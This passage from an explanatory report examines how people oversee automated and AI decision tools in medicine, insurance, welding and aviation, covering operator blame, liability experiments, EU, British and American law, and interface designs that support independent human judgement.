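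Beebe had the knowledge to disagree and a formal way to do it. But she could face serious consequences for overriding a true alert and none for following a false one. Some asymmetry is sensible, because untreated sepsis can kill within hours and an unnecessary blood test rarely does much harm. Penalties become unfair when they depend only on how the case turned out. A nurse who overrides 20 alerts for good reasons may be right 19 times and still be disciplined for the other override. It would be fairer to judge an override by whether it was reasonable given what the nurse knew.

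In the trades, the right to stop work usually concerns the worker's own safety. American safety regulations protect employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, if there is no time to have the danger removed in the normal way. This covers a welder asked to work beside a leaking gas line, but it does not obviously cover one who thinks a preset will leave a hidden fault in a bridge, because the danger is to people who will cross it later. That welder depends on the employer's rules. As the 800-amp example showed, the welding procedure may not let the welder correct the setting. The welder's only real authority is then the right to stop and call an engineer, which is of little use if the shop docks pay for the lost hour.

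### Blame without control

Official guidance generally leaves responsibility with the operator. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, quotes an Australian safety commission as saying that responsibility for the accuracy of an AI scribe's notes "remains with the clinician". Bala, an analyst who contributes to a medical billing company, agrees, but warns practices not to count on the same saved time for both reviewing notes and seeing extra patients. The clinician who signs the notes may have no say in how many appointments are scheduled.

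Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure even when they had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots mishandled the aircraft and 228 people died. The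 operators made serious mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that the early accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid much less attention to the designs and working arrangements that made them likely.

Two selected accidents cannot show how often this happens, but an experiment provides broader support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When both had made an error, participants blamed the human more.

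In the insurance cases, by contrast, patients sued Cigna and UnitedHealth rather than the doctors who signed the refusals. A company is more attractive to sue than its employee because it has more money, and lawyers can use written targets as evidence. The operator is more likely to take the blame alone when nobody outside the organisation can see how it arranged the work. For example, a radiologist accused of missing a tumour would struggle to cite their workload in their defence if the hospital never recorded it.

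A radiologist who had the image, enough time and the authority to disagree made a real decision and can reasonably be held responsible for it. The five-part test distinguishes operators like this from crumple zones fairly well. An operator who lacked evidence, time or authority should carry less of the blame, and whoever withheld them should carry more.

### How jurors judge disagreement with AI

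The possibility of a lawsuit may push operators towards the software's answer. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to imagine they were jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied what an AI had found in the same scan.

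When the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had caught, about 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Disagreeing with the AI therefore added to the radiologist's risk, but agreeing with it did not clearly reduce that risk compared with having no AI. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, at least in the brain bleed case.

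The participants each read a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating for hours as a jury might. In every version the radiologist had missed a real disease, so the experiment did not cover a radiologist who follows a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a biopsy.

An earlier study of treatment decisions, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), found that mock jurors judged a physician more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI advised unusual care, physicians gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. Jurors seem to treat both the AI's recommendation and ordinary medical practice as evidence of what a reasonable doctor would have done.

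In the earlier weld example, a careful inspector repaired any weld with more than a one in eleven chance of a fault. If the inspector expects twice the blame for missing a fault that the software had flagged, that miss becomes 20 times as bad for the inspector as a needless repair, instead of ten times. It is then safer for the inspector to repair any flagged weld with more than a one in 21 chance (about 5%) of a fault, and the employer pays for the extra repairs.

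Fear of blame may sometimes improve decisions. The inspector who put the chance of a fault at 6%, when it was really 28%, gave the software as little weight as Agarwal's radiologists did. Fear of blame would make that inspector repair the weld, which is the right decision. But it would worsen the decisions of an inspector who already trusts the software too much. Employers can't rely on liability to correct an operator's judgement when they don't know whether the operator trusts the software too little or too much.

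### What European and British law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out the human oversight required for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems for hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

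Neither article sets a minimum time for a review, a maximum workload or a share of errors that the overseer must catch. An employer could meet much of Article 26 with a training certificate and a line in a job description. Somebody could argue that a person with four seconds per case lacks "support", and a court may well agree, but the Act does not settle the question. Software that only follows rules written entirely by people also generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so a simple synergic line, or a list like PxDx, might not be covered.

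Under the original Act, most of these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether an employer is already bound depends on whether the proposal became law, and in what form.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is older and protects the person affected by the decision. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but these require safeguards, including the right to have a human look at the case. The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because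 an organisation can add a person who approves everything.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it her score. SCHUFA said it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at what determined the result, much as Judge Drozd later did in the Cigna case.

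The judgment does not specify how strongly a bank can rely on the score. To judge whether a bank relies on it too strongly, a regulator would need to know how often the bank follows the score, and also what the loan officers looked at, how long they took and what they did with the bad scores.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that let organisations make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, provided that people can find out about them, contest them and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, has for years asked whether the reviewer really has discretion to change the result or simply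 applies it. This is a better test than whether a person was present, but employers still cannot use it to work out how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day.

### What American law requires

In American law, a clinician's ability to check software can be a reason not to regulate it. In 2016 Congress exempted certain clinical software from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, so the mammography and colonoscopy tools remain under the device rules.

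The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed its interpretation of which software counts as a device in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version treated software that gives a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against some of this software when only one option is clinically appropriate.

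This makes some practical sense, since adding bad options to a list does not help a doctor. But the exemption depends on what the clinician could review. It doesn't require anyone to find out whether clinicians do review it, or hospitals to give them the time. A supplier can satisfy the condition with a clear explanation and good references that nobody opens. The clinician's check then replaces the agency's, so the software may be used without either check.

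California's law on insurers is more direct. Section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code, on which the patients in the Cigna case rely, allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to refuse or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, added rules for insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in these reviews. That wording is so broad that an insurer would gain little by arguing that its list is not an algorithm. Under the bill, the tool must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances and must not replace the professional's decision.

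The California law sets no minimum review time, so it is unclear whether a doctor who opens each file for ten seconds complies. Federal law also overrides state insurance rules for many plans that employers fund themselves, which limits the law's reach. Still, it specifies which decision a person must make and what kind of person must make it, which gives a court a clearer standard to apply than a general duty of oversight.

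### Reducing oversight in stages

Most of these rules set a fixed amount of human involvement, although a new tool needs closer checking than one with a long record. A Utah pilot that began in October 2026 instead reduces physician review as the tool treats more patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the decisions afterwards for the next 400 patients, then check a weekly sample.

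This way, physicians spend their time where they know least about the tool. They also don't have to approve thousands of nearly always correct prescriptions one by one, which people do badly. The low stakes help too, since a patient who gets the wrong acne cream can usually stop using it when the review finds the mistake.

These samples are small, however. If physicians review 100 patients and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients without an error, the limit is 0.6%, which is probably good enough for acne cream but would be alarming for a drug that can kill. These limits assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only 40%, the limits rise to about 7.5% and 1.5%. Deliberately planting a few errors would help show what share the physicians notice.

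A staged scheme should not reduce its checks just because it has reached a set number of patients. It also needs to state in advance how many errors, and of what kind, would return it to full review. Otherwise the company and the state may find reasons to continue once the pilot is popular. Similarly, a factory with a new adaptive welding system could cut open every test joint at first and a sample later, then return to testing every joint when the material or the software changes.

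### Whether oversight rules make bad systems respectable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) makes a more basic objection to all such rules. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they share two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting and correcting the algorithm's errors. Second, because the policies assume that people can do this, they give agencies a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that would otherwise have been hard to defend. Officials can answer criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision, and they can blame that human when something goes wrong.

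Green wants the agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that tests support the planned form of human oversight. He wants the public to be able to review that case before anyone approves the system. This would shift the burden of proof from the person using the algorithm to the agency adopting it.

Green's first claim is arguably too sweeping. The call workers in Allegheny County often resisted wrong scores, and Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries among children when social workers could consult an algorithm. Both groups had information that the software lacked, and time to discuss it. Green is right about many arrangements, but his argument works best as a reason to require evidence about each one, which is how he uses it.

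Other researchers accept much of the criticism and try to design better oversight. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that institutions should not assume that overseers are competent or well motivated, and should build in checks on them, such as collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. Gaube and colleagues treat time, resources and clear responsibilities as part of the oversight system. They also add a layer above the front line, in which a compliance officer could, for example, order a model to be retrained on the basis of patients' reports. A compliance officer with enough power might also be able to fix a radiologist's excessive workload, which the radiologist cannot do alone. However, each new layer can become a formality in the same way as the first.

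People who think a decision about them is wrong also need someone who will listen to them and can change it. This reason for keeping a person involved has little to do with catching errors in bulk. Van Terheyden got his money back because an outside doctor finally read his medical record. But this need justifies a good appeals process, not a signature on every case. Cigna's system had the signatures, and the company estimated that 95% of patients would never appeal.

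Green's proposal would probably have stopped PxDx in its reported form, since Cigna could hardly have shown that doctors catch wrong refusals in 1.2 seconds. It would be harder on well-meaning small organisations. If software is wrong once in 100 cases, a clinic or welding shop may need thousands of cases to measure how well its staff catch the errors, and most will never have that many. Suppliers and regulators could run those tests under realistic workloads and publish the results, including the number of cases per hour at which people stopped noticing mistakes. An employer who then set a faster pace would find it difficult to blame the operator.

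## Interfaces and workflows that support independent judgement

An operator with enough time and authority can still make errors because of how the software presents its recommendation. Designers can change whether and when the recommendation appears, and what the operator sees beside it. None of these changes prevents every kind of error, and some that prevent one kind make another more likely.

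### Who should answer first

The standard advice for avoiding anchoring is to decide before looking at the recommendation. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this advice in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), giving 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. They instructed the AI, a version of GPT-4, to give its own analysis, compare it with the physician's and criticise both.

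One group of physicians read the AI's suggestions before answering. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

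The 75% comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI's. The 3-point difference between the two orders may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). That group also took about a minute less per case, out of roughly 11 minutes, though this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

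These results do not refute the usual advice to decide first. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, which were mostly good, so physicians who anchored on them were usually anchoring on a sensible answer. Deciding first should help most when the software is wrong, and this trial provides little evidence about such cases. In the group that decided first, the AI's response improved final diagnoses and next steps in 52 cases but worsened them in 12.

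The trial also showed that deciding first has a drawback, since the AI can anchor on the physician's diagnoses. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, and in 3% when the AI had gone first. The 3% figure also suggests that physicians who saw the AI's list first did not simply copy it. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answers did not always prevent anchoring.

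A second opinion is worth much less when it is not independent, as in the earlier weld example. An AI that has picked up the physician's diagnoses will tend to agree with them, right or wrong. Nearly all the physicians in the trial said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses.

To keep the two opinions independent of each other, the software can analyse the case in a separate run that never receives the physician's answer, and the screen can hide the result until the physician has committed to an answer. Writing an answer still takes the physician time, but it gives the hospital a record of what its physicians thought before they saw the recommendation, which the hospital needs to measure appropriate reliance.

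Deciding first is therefore most worthwhile where the operator has information the software lacks, or where a wrong recommendation could do serious harm. For routine cases with accurate software, seeing the recommendation first may be as good or better. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, only one of which had compared the two orders. That study's results also favoured showing the AI's answer first.

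### Making people stop and think

Deciding first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people think before they accept a recommendation. Clinicians already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. The study recruited 199 members of the public online. Each saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

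The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. The three worked about equally well, so the table combines them to show how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
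|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with an explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI with an explanation and forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate on questions where the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better there. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference. These averages imply that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72% without forcing. So forcing raised c, the share of the software's wrong answers that people corrected, but it seems to have lowered f, the share of its right answers that they kept.

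If those rates stayed the same, the gain and the loss would cancel out if the software were right about 79% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. The averages are too imprecise to take these figures literally, and the drop in f may be chance. But the figures show why a design that works well in an experiment where the software is often wrong may not suit a reliable tool, unless the errors it prevents are especially harmful.

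People found the system more complex with forcing, and they tended to give the most protective designs the lowest ratings for liking and trust. One expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate more friction than consumers do. That may be true of a surgeon with one decision to make. But for a clinician with 40 draft notes to sign, a 30-second wait on each would take 20 minutes a day, and the clinician could easily spend that time reading something else.

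Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they were least effective for people who don't much enjoy mental effort (a low "need for cognition"). Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar pattern for the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement ingredient, but people with high and low need for cognition both benefited on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove.

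Another approach is to show only part of the solution, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). People relied less on the AI's wrong suggestions when they saw a partial explanation than when they saw none. A full explanation reduced this reliance further, perhaps because people could check it quickly.

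### Warnings about the recommendation itself

Forcing slows every decision, including the many in which the recommendation is right. A warning cue marks the recommendations most likely to be wrong, so operators can spend their time on those. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that they could consult if they wished. As in Qazi's earlier trial, the physicians had training in using AI, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors.

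Half the physicians also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which reminded them that it makes mistakes. The other was an accuracy rating for the specific recommendation, with a traffic-light colour. Three language models from different companies each rated the recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings. According to the trial plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, the light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

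Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points. If planted errors did similar damage here, the cues undid about half of it, but this comparison is rough because the trials used different software. The gain is averaged over all six cases, so it could reflect better resistance to wrong advice, better use of right advice, or both. No group saw only one of the two cues, so either could have produced the gain.

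The cues may work less well on language models' own mistakes. The researchers had altered the recommendations, so even ChatGPT, one of the three raters, had a fair chance of detecting that something was wrong. When a model makes the mistake itself, it has already failed to detect it once, and other models trained on similar material may be prone to the same error, so all three could rate it well. A hospital that wants to use these cues should first test them on real model errors.

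A green light may also encourage people to look less carefully. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians saw how certain the AI was. In one, seeing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI expressed high certainty. The thresholds in Qazi's trial make green rare, since a single rater at 99% turns the light orange. That protects against false reassurance, but if nearly every sound recommendation is orange, physicians will probably learn to ignore orange.

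### Explanations and the evidence behind them

An explanation is supposed to help the operator see whether the software has a good reason for its recommendation. The best results come from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), one with 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland and the other with 113 American radiologists. The workers inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in seven.

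Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100, the AI's estimate of how likely the board or lung was to be sound. Half of each group also saw a heatmap, an image in which colour marks the areas that most affected the score. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on sound and faulty images.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
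|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Participants took no longer with the heatmap in either experiment. The factory workers who had it got better both at following right predictions and at overruling wrong ones, and 73.1% of them beat the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Nobody worked without the AI, so the experiment does not show whether these workers did better than they would have unaided.

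The radiologists improved only because they followed correct predictions more often. They overruled slightly fewer of the wrong ones, although that difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the heatmap made them more accurate on average but also more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

The AI's claim is easier to check in the factory task than in the radiology task. The factory workers also had a picture of a faultless board, so if the heatmap marked a corner, they could compare that corner in the two images and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the lesion, and has to judge whether the marked shadow looks like a lesion. The factory result fits well with five studies cited in *AI Watchdog*, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong recommendations only when checking the recommendation took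 less effort than doing the task unaided.

Other tests of explanations have been less encouraging. Of the 13 clinical studies in Jackson's review that measured the effect of explanations on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. This count doesn't account for each study's size or quality, and only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinical work. But it is enough to show that adding an explanation is not always safe. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent, without examining the explanation itself.

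Showing people the evidence may work better than explaining how the software assessed it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers saw an AI's verdicts on whether various claims were true and could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same page. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they saw an explanation. They opened the documents less often when they also had an explanation to read.

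This preference for evidence was so strong in early trials of the experiment that some people read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then set a five-minute limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the evidence was behind links to other websites. Participants opened the links only 22–28% of the time. It seems that people will check evidence if it is in front of them, but most won't go looking for it.

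For an AI scribe, this suggests that clicking a sentence in the draft should show the words in the transcript it came from. A clinician who doubted "Thumb spica applied" could then see the retraction within seconds. But this would not reveal a fact the draft had left out, because there would be no sentence to click. To reveal omissions, the software would have to mark the parts of the transcript it had not used, and clinicians would have to find time to read them.

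### Helping before there is an answer

All these designs begin with a complete recommendation and are meant to make people treat it more carefully. Software can instead help people gather and compare facts, and leave the conclusion to them. Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to decide where to land when they could not reach their destination.

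All the pilots had a tablet with a map and a table of nearby airports. Eight had nothing more. For another eight, the tablet also recommended up to three airports when the emergency began. A third group got no recommendations, but throughout the flight the table highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. The last group got these highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

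In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg's airport. The software, which did not account for traffic, recommended nearby Hanover. Hanover looked like an obvious choice, but other aircraft bound for Hamburg would be heading there too.

| What the tablet offered | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Neither hints nor recommendations | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
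| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Because the groups were so small, only the difference between the first two rows is unlikely to be chance. The researchers had told every pilot that the software considered only what the table showed, and had encouraged them to consider anything they would on a real flight. Most of those who saw a recommendation still overlooked the traffic. Telling people in advance about a tool's limits in general terms is therefore weak protection against such oversights.

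The hints could mislead pilots too. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet and the table marked this in red. Pilots without the highlights barely mentioned the runway. Several who saw them said the wet runway was not a problem but still found the colour hard to ignore. One said the red marking was why they had looked at Hanover.

Combining hints with recommendations may have helped when time was short. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and almost every pilot chose to divert to Casablanca. Pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although this could be chance. Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca for emergencies, so the recommendation merely confirmed their plan. Pilots with only the recommendation had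 to work out whether it made sense before deciding.

Preparation did not always help. After an engine failure, the pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine, by which time the aircraft had moved and their earlier plans were out of date. When Hamburg airport closed, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing rather than for choosing among convenient airports.

Of the 32 pilots, 30 said that the most useful thing was having so much information in one place, which even the plainest version provided. Seventeen asked what the software had taken into account, for example whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Far fewer asked how it reached its recommendations, which is the question that research on explanations has mostly addressed.

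Zhang and colleagues also describe a tool for pathologists that takes them to suspicious areas of a tissue sample without revealing whether the software has classified each one as cancer. Its designers made it very sensitive, so that if none of these areas contains a tumour, the rest of the sample probably doesn't either. The pathologist still makes every diagnosis but has much less to search. This protects against anchoring on the software's diagnosis, but a cancer that the software doesn't mark is as easy to miss as it would be with ordinary computer-aided detection.

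### Sending only some cases to a person

If software handles the cases it is good at and sends the rest to a person, that person has fewer cases to check, and a larger share of them need attention. The simplest rule is to send the person every case where the software's confidence is below a threshold, but this ignores whether the person would do any better.

In learning to defer, developers train the software to consider that as well. Let p be the chance that the software is right about a case and h the chance that a person would be. Let k be the cost of the person's time, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If the software decides, the expected cost is 1 − p. If the person decides, it is (1 − h) + k. Passing the case on is therefore worthwhile when

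h − p > k

Suppose an inspector's time costs $5 per weld image and a mistake costs $500, so k is 0.01. On blurred images, the software is right 70% of the time and the inspector 65%. On images of an unusual joint, the software is right 95% of the time and the inspector 99%. The better rule sends the inspector the unusual joints and leaves the blurred images to the software. A rule that sent the inspector every image with software confidence below 90% would do the reverse.

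Everett and colleagues describe an application by Wilder and others (2020), who trained software to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The training aimed to make the software most accurate where pathologists were weakest, and to teach it when to request a pathologist's judgement. The method needs records of people's past decisions and the correct answers, which few workplaces have. The estimate of h also goes out of date when the staff change, or when people behave differently because they know that the software has passed a case on, as clinicians did in the earlier experiment on selective prediction.

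The largest trial of selective review, the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI mentioned earlier, used a simpler rule. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Because a radiologist read every examination, the AI never cleared anyone by itself. The 44% fall in reading work implies about 1.1 readings per woman instead of the usual two.

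The trial's main question was whether this would lead to more missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. That was 82 cancers with the AI and 93 without it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

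The difference in interval cancers is often described as a 12% reduction, but it was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, and the results rule out a larger one. The results therefore show that radiologists did much less reading without a large increase in interval cancers.

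Screening with the AI also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The first figure should be read with care because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. The AI-supported group had about 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish these cases.

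This arrangement is riskiest for women whose cancer gets a low score, because only one radiologist reads their mammograms. In a study of past mammograms, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. With the older version, about one in eight of these cancers would therefore have had a single reader. Because versions differ, a clinic should recheck its rule for assigning readers whenever the supplier updates the software.

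MASAI tested the scores and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also did not test learning to defer, because the rule did not depend on which cases radiologists read well. But it measured what happened to patients in ordinary screening, which none of the other experiments in this section did.

### An illustration: a weld-settings screen

No published test shows which of these designs would help welders. The screen described here is an invented example of how they might be combined on a synergic welding machine. It uses Weco's assumptions and EWM's guide values from earlier in this report, as if both belonged to the same machine. The job is a fillet weld with a 10 mm throat, running up a vertical corner.

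| Part of the screen | What the welder sees |
|---|---|
| Question at the start of the job | "Which position?", with no answer already selected |
| Assumptions of the usual preset | Fillet weld, horizontal-vertical, torch 10 mm from the work |
| Comparison with this job | Position: different (in amber) |
| Suggested start | 4.2 m/min and 19 V, from the guide for vertical welds, with a reminder to run a test bead |
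| Limits in the welding procedure | 17.7 to 20.3 V |
| During the weld | Actual voltage and current, beside the expected 165 A |

The question comes first because only the welder knows which way the joint faces. It is a mild form of cognitive forcing and takes a second or two. Welders who make the same joint all day would find it irritating before every weld, so the machine should display it only when the job changes.

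Once the welder has chosen the vertical position, the screen does not show the horizontal preset of 9.5 m/min and 29 V, because even with a warning it would give the welder a number to anchor on. If the machine has no tested values for the position, it should leave the setting blank and display the reason. As in selective referral, the machine leaves the decision to the welder when it has no good basis for making it.

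The list of assumptions shows what the software took into account, which most of the pilots asked about. It appears at the moment of decision and compares each assumption with the job, because a general warning beforehand barely helped the pilots. The screen should use amber only for important differences. If it also coloured every small deviation in voltage, welders might avoid harmless settings, as some pilots avoided Berlin, or stop noticing the colour.

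The live readings support the welder's judgement during the work. If the current falls well below 165 A while the wire speed stays the same, the stick-out may have grown, which is hard to see from the arc. The screen should show the reading and leave the welder to find the cause. It should also keep showing the actual voltage after the weld, which the machines in eekpod's shop do for only five seconds.

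Departing from the suggestion should be as easy as accepting it. Within the procedure's limits, the welder should be able to turn the dial and start welding without entering a password or closing a dialog box. Giving a reason should be optional and take one tap, because a compulsory form would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. If the welder wants a setting outside the limits, the screen should offer a quick way to call the engineer, since the welder may have found a mistake in the procedure.

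With this design, a welder in a hurry may tap "horizontal" out of habit, and the screen will then show every assumption as met. The screen also cannot list everything that matters. It omits problems such as a wide gap or a damp plate, and a list with no amber may make the welder less likely to look for them.

A manufacturer could test the screen by giving this version to some welders and the ordinary one to others. Both groups would do some jobs that suit the usual preset and some that don't. The manufacturer would need to record how often welders used a bad setting, how often they changed a good one, and how long each job took. Some jobs should have a problem that the screen does not mention, such as a badly fitting joint, to test whether welders still notice it.

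## Practice without the tool and checks on performance

A good screen can help a welder question an individual preset, but it cannot maintain a skill the welder no longer uses or show the employer whether welders catch bad presets. An organisation therefore also needs regular practice without the software and a way to measure how operators handle the software's mistakes. Airlines have the most experience with this kind of practice.

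### How airlines keep up manual flying

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert, asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions permit. At least periodically, pilots should fly the whole departure and arrival this way. The captain decides each time, based on the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. The alert advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Pilots can also turn off only part of the automation, for example by steering by hand while the autothrottle controls engine power.

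The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and adds that airlines should regularly evaluate pilots' manual flying. It warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not reveal a pilot's real skill. It therefore recommends including unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual steering cues, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. This tests pilots' thinking as well as their handling of the aircraft, and the pilots in Casner's simulator study had more trouble with the thinking.

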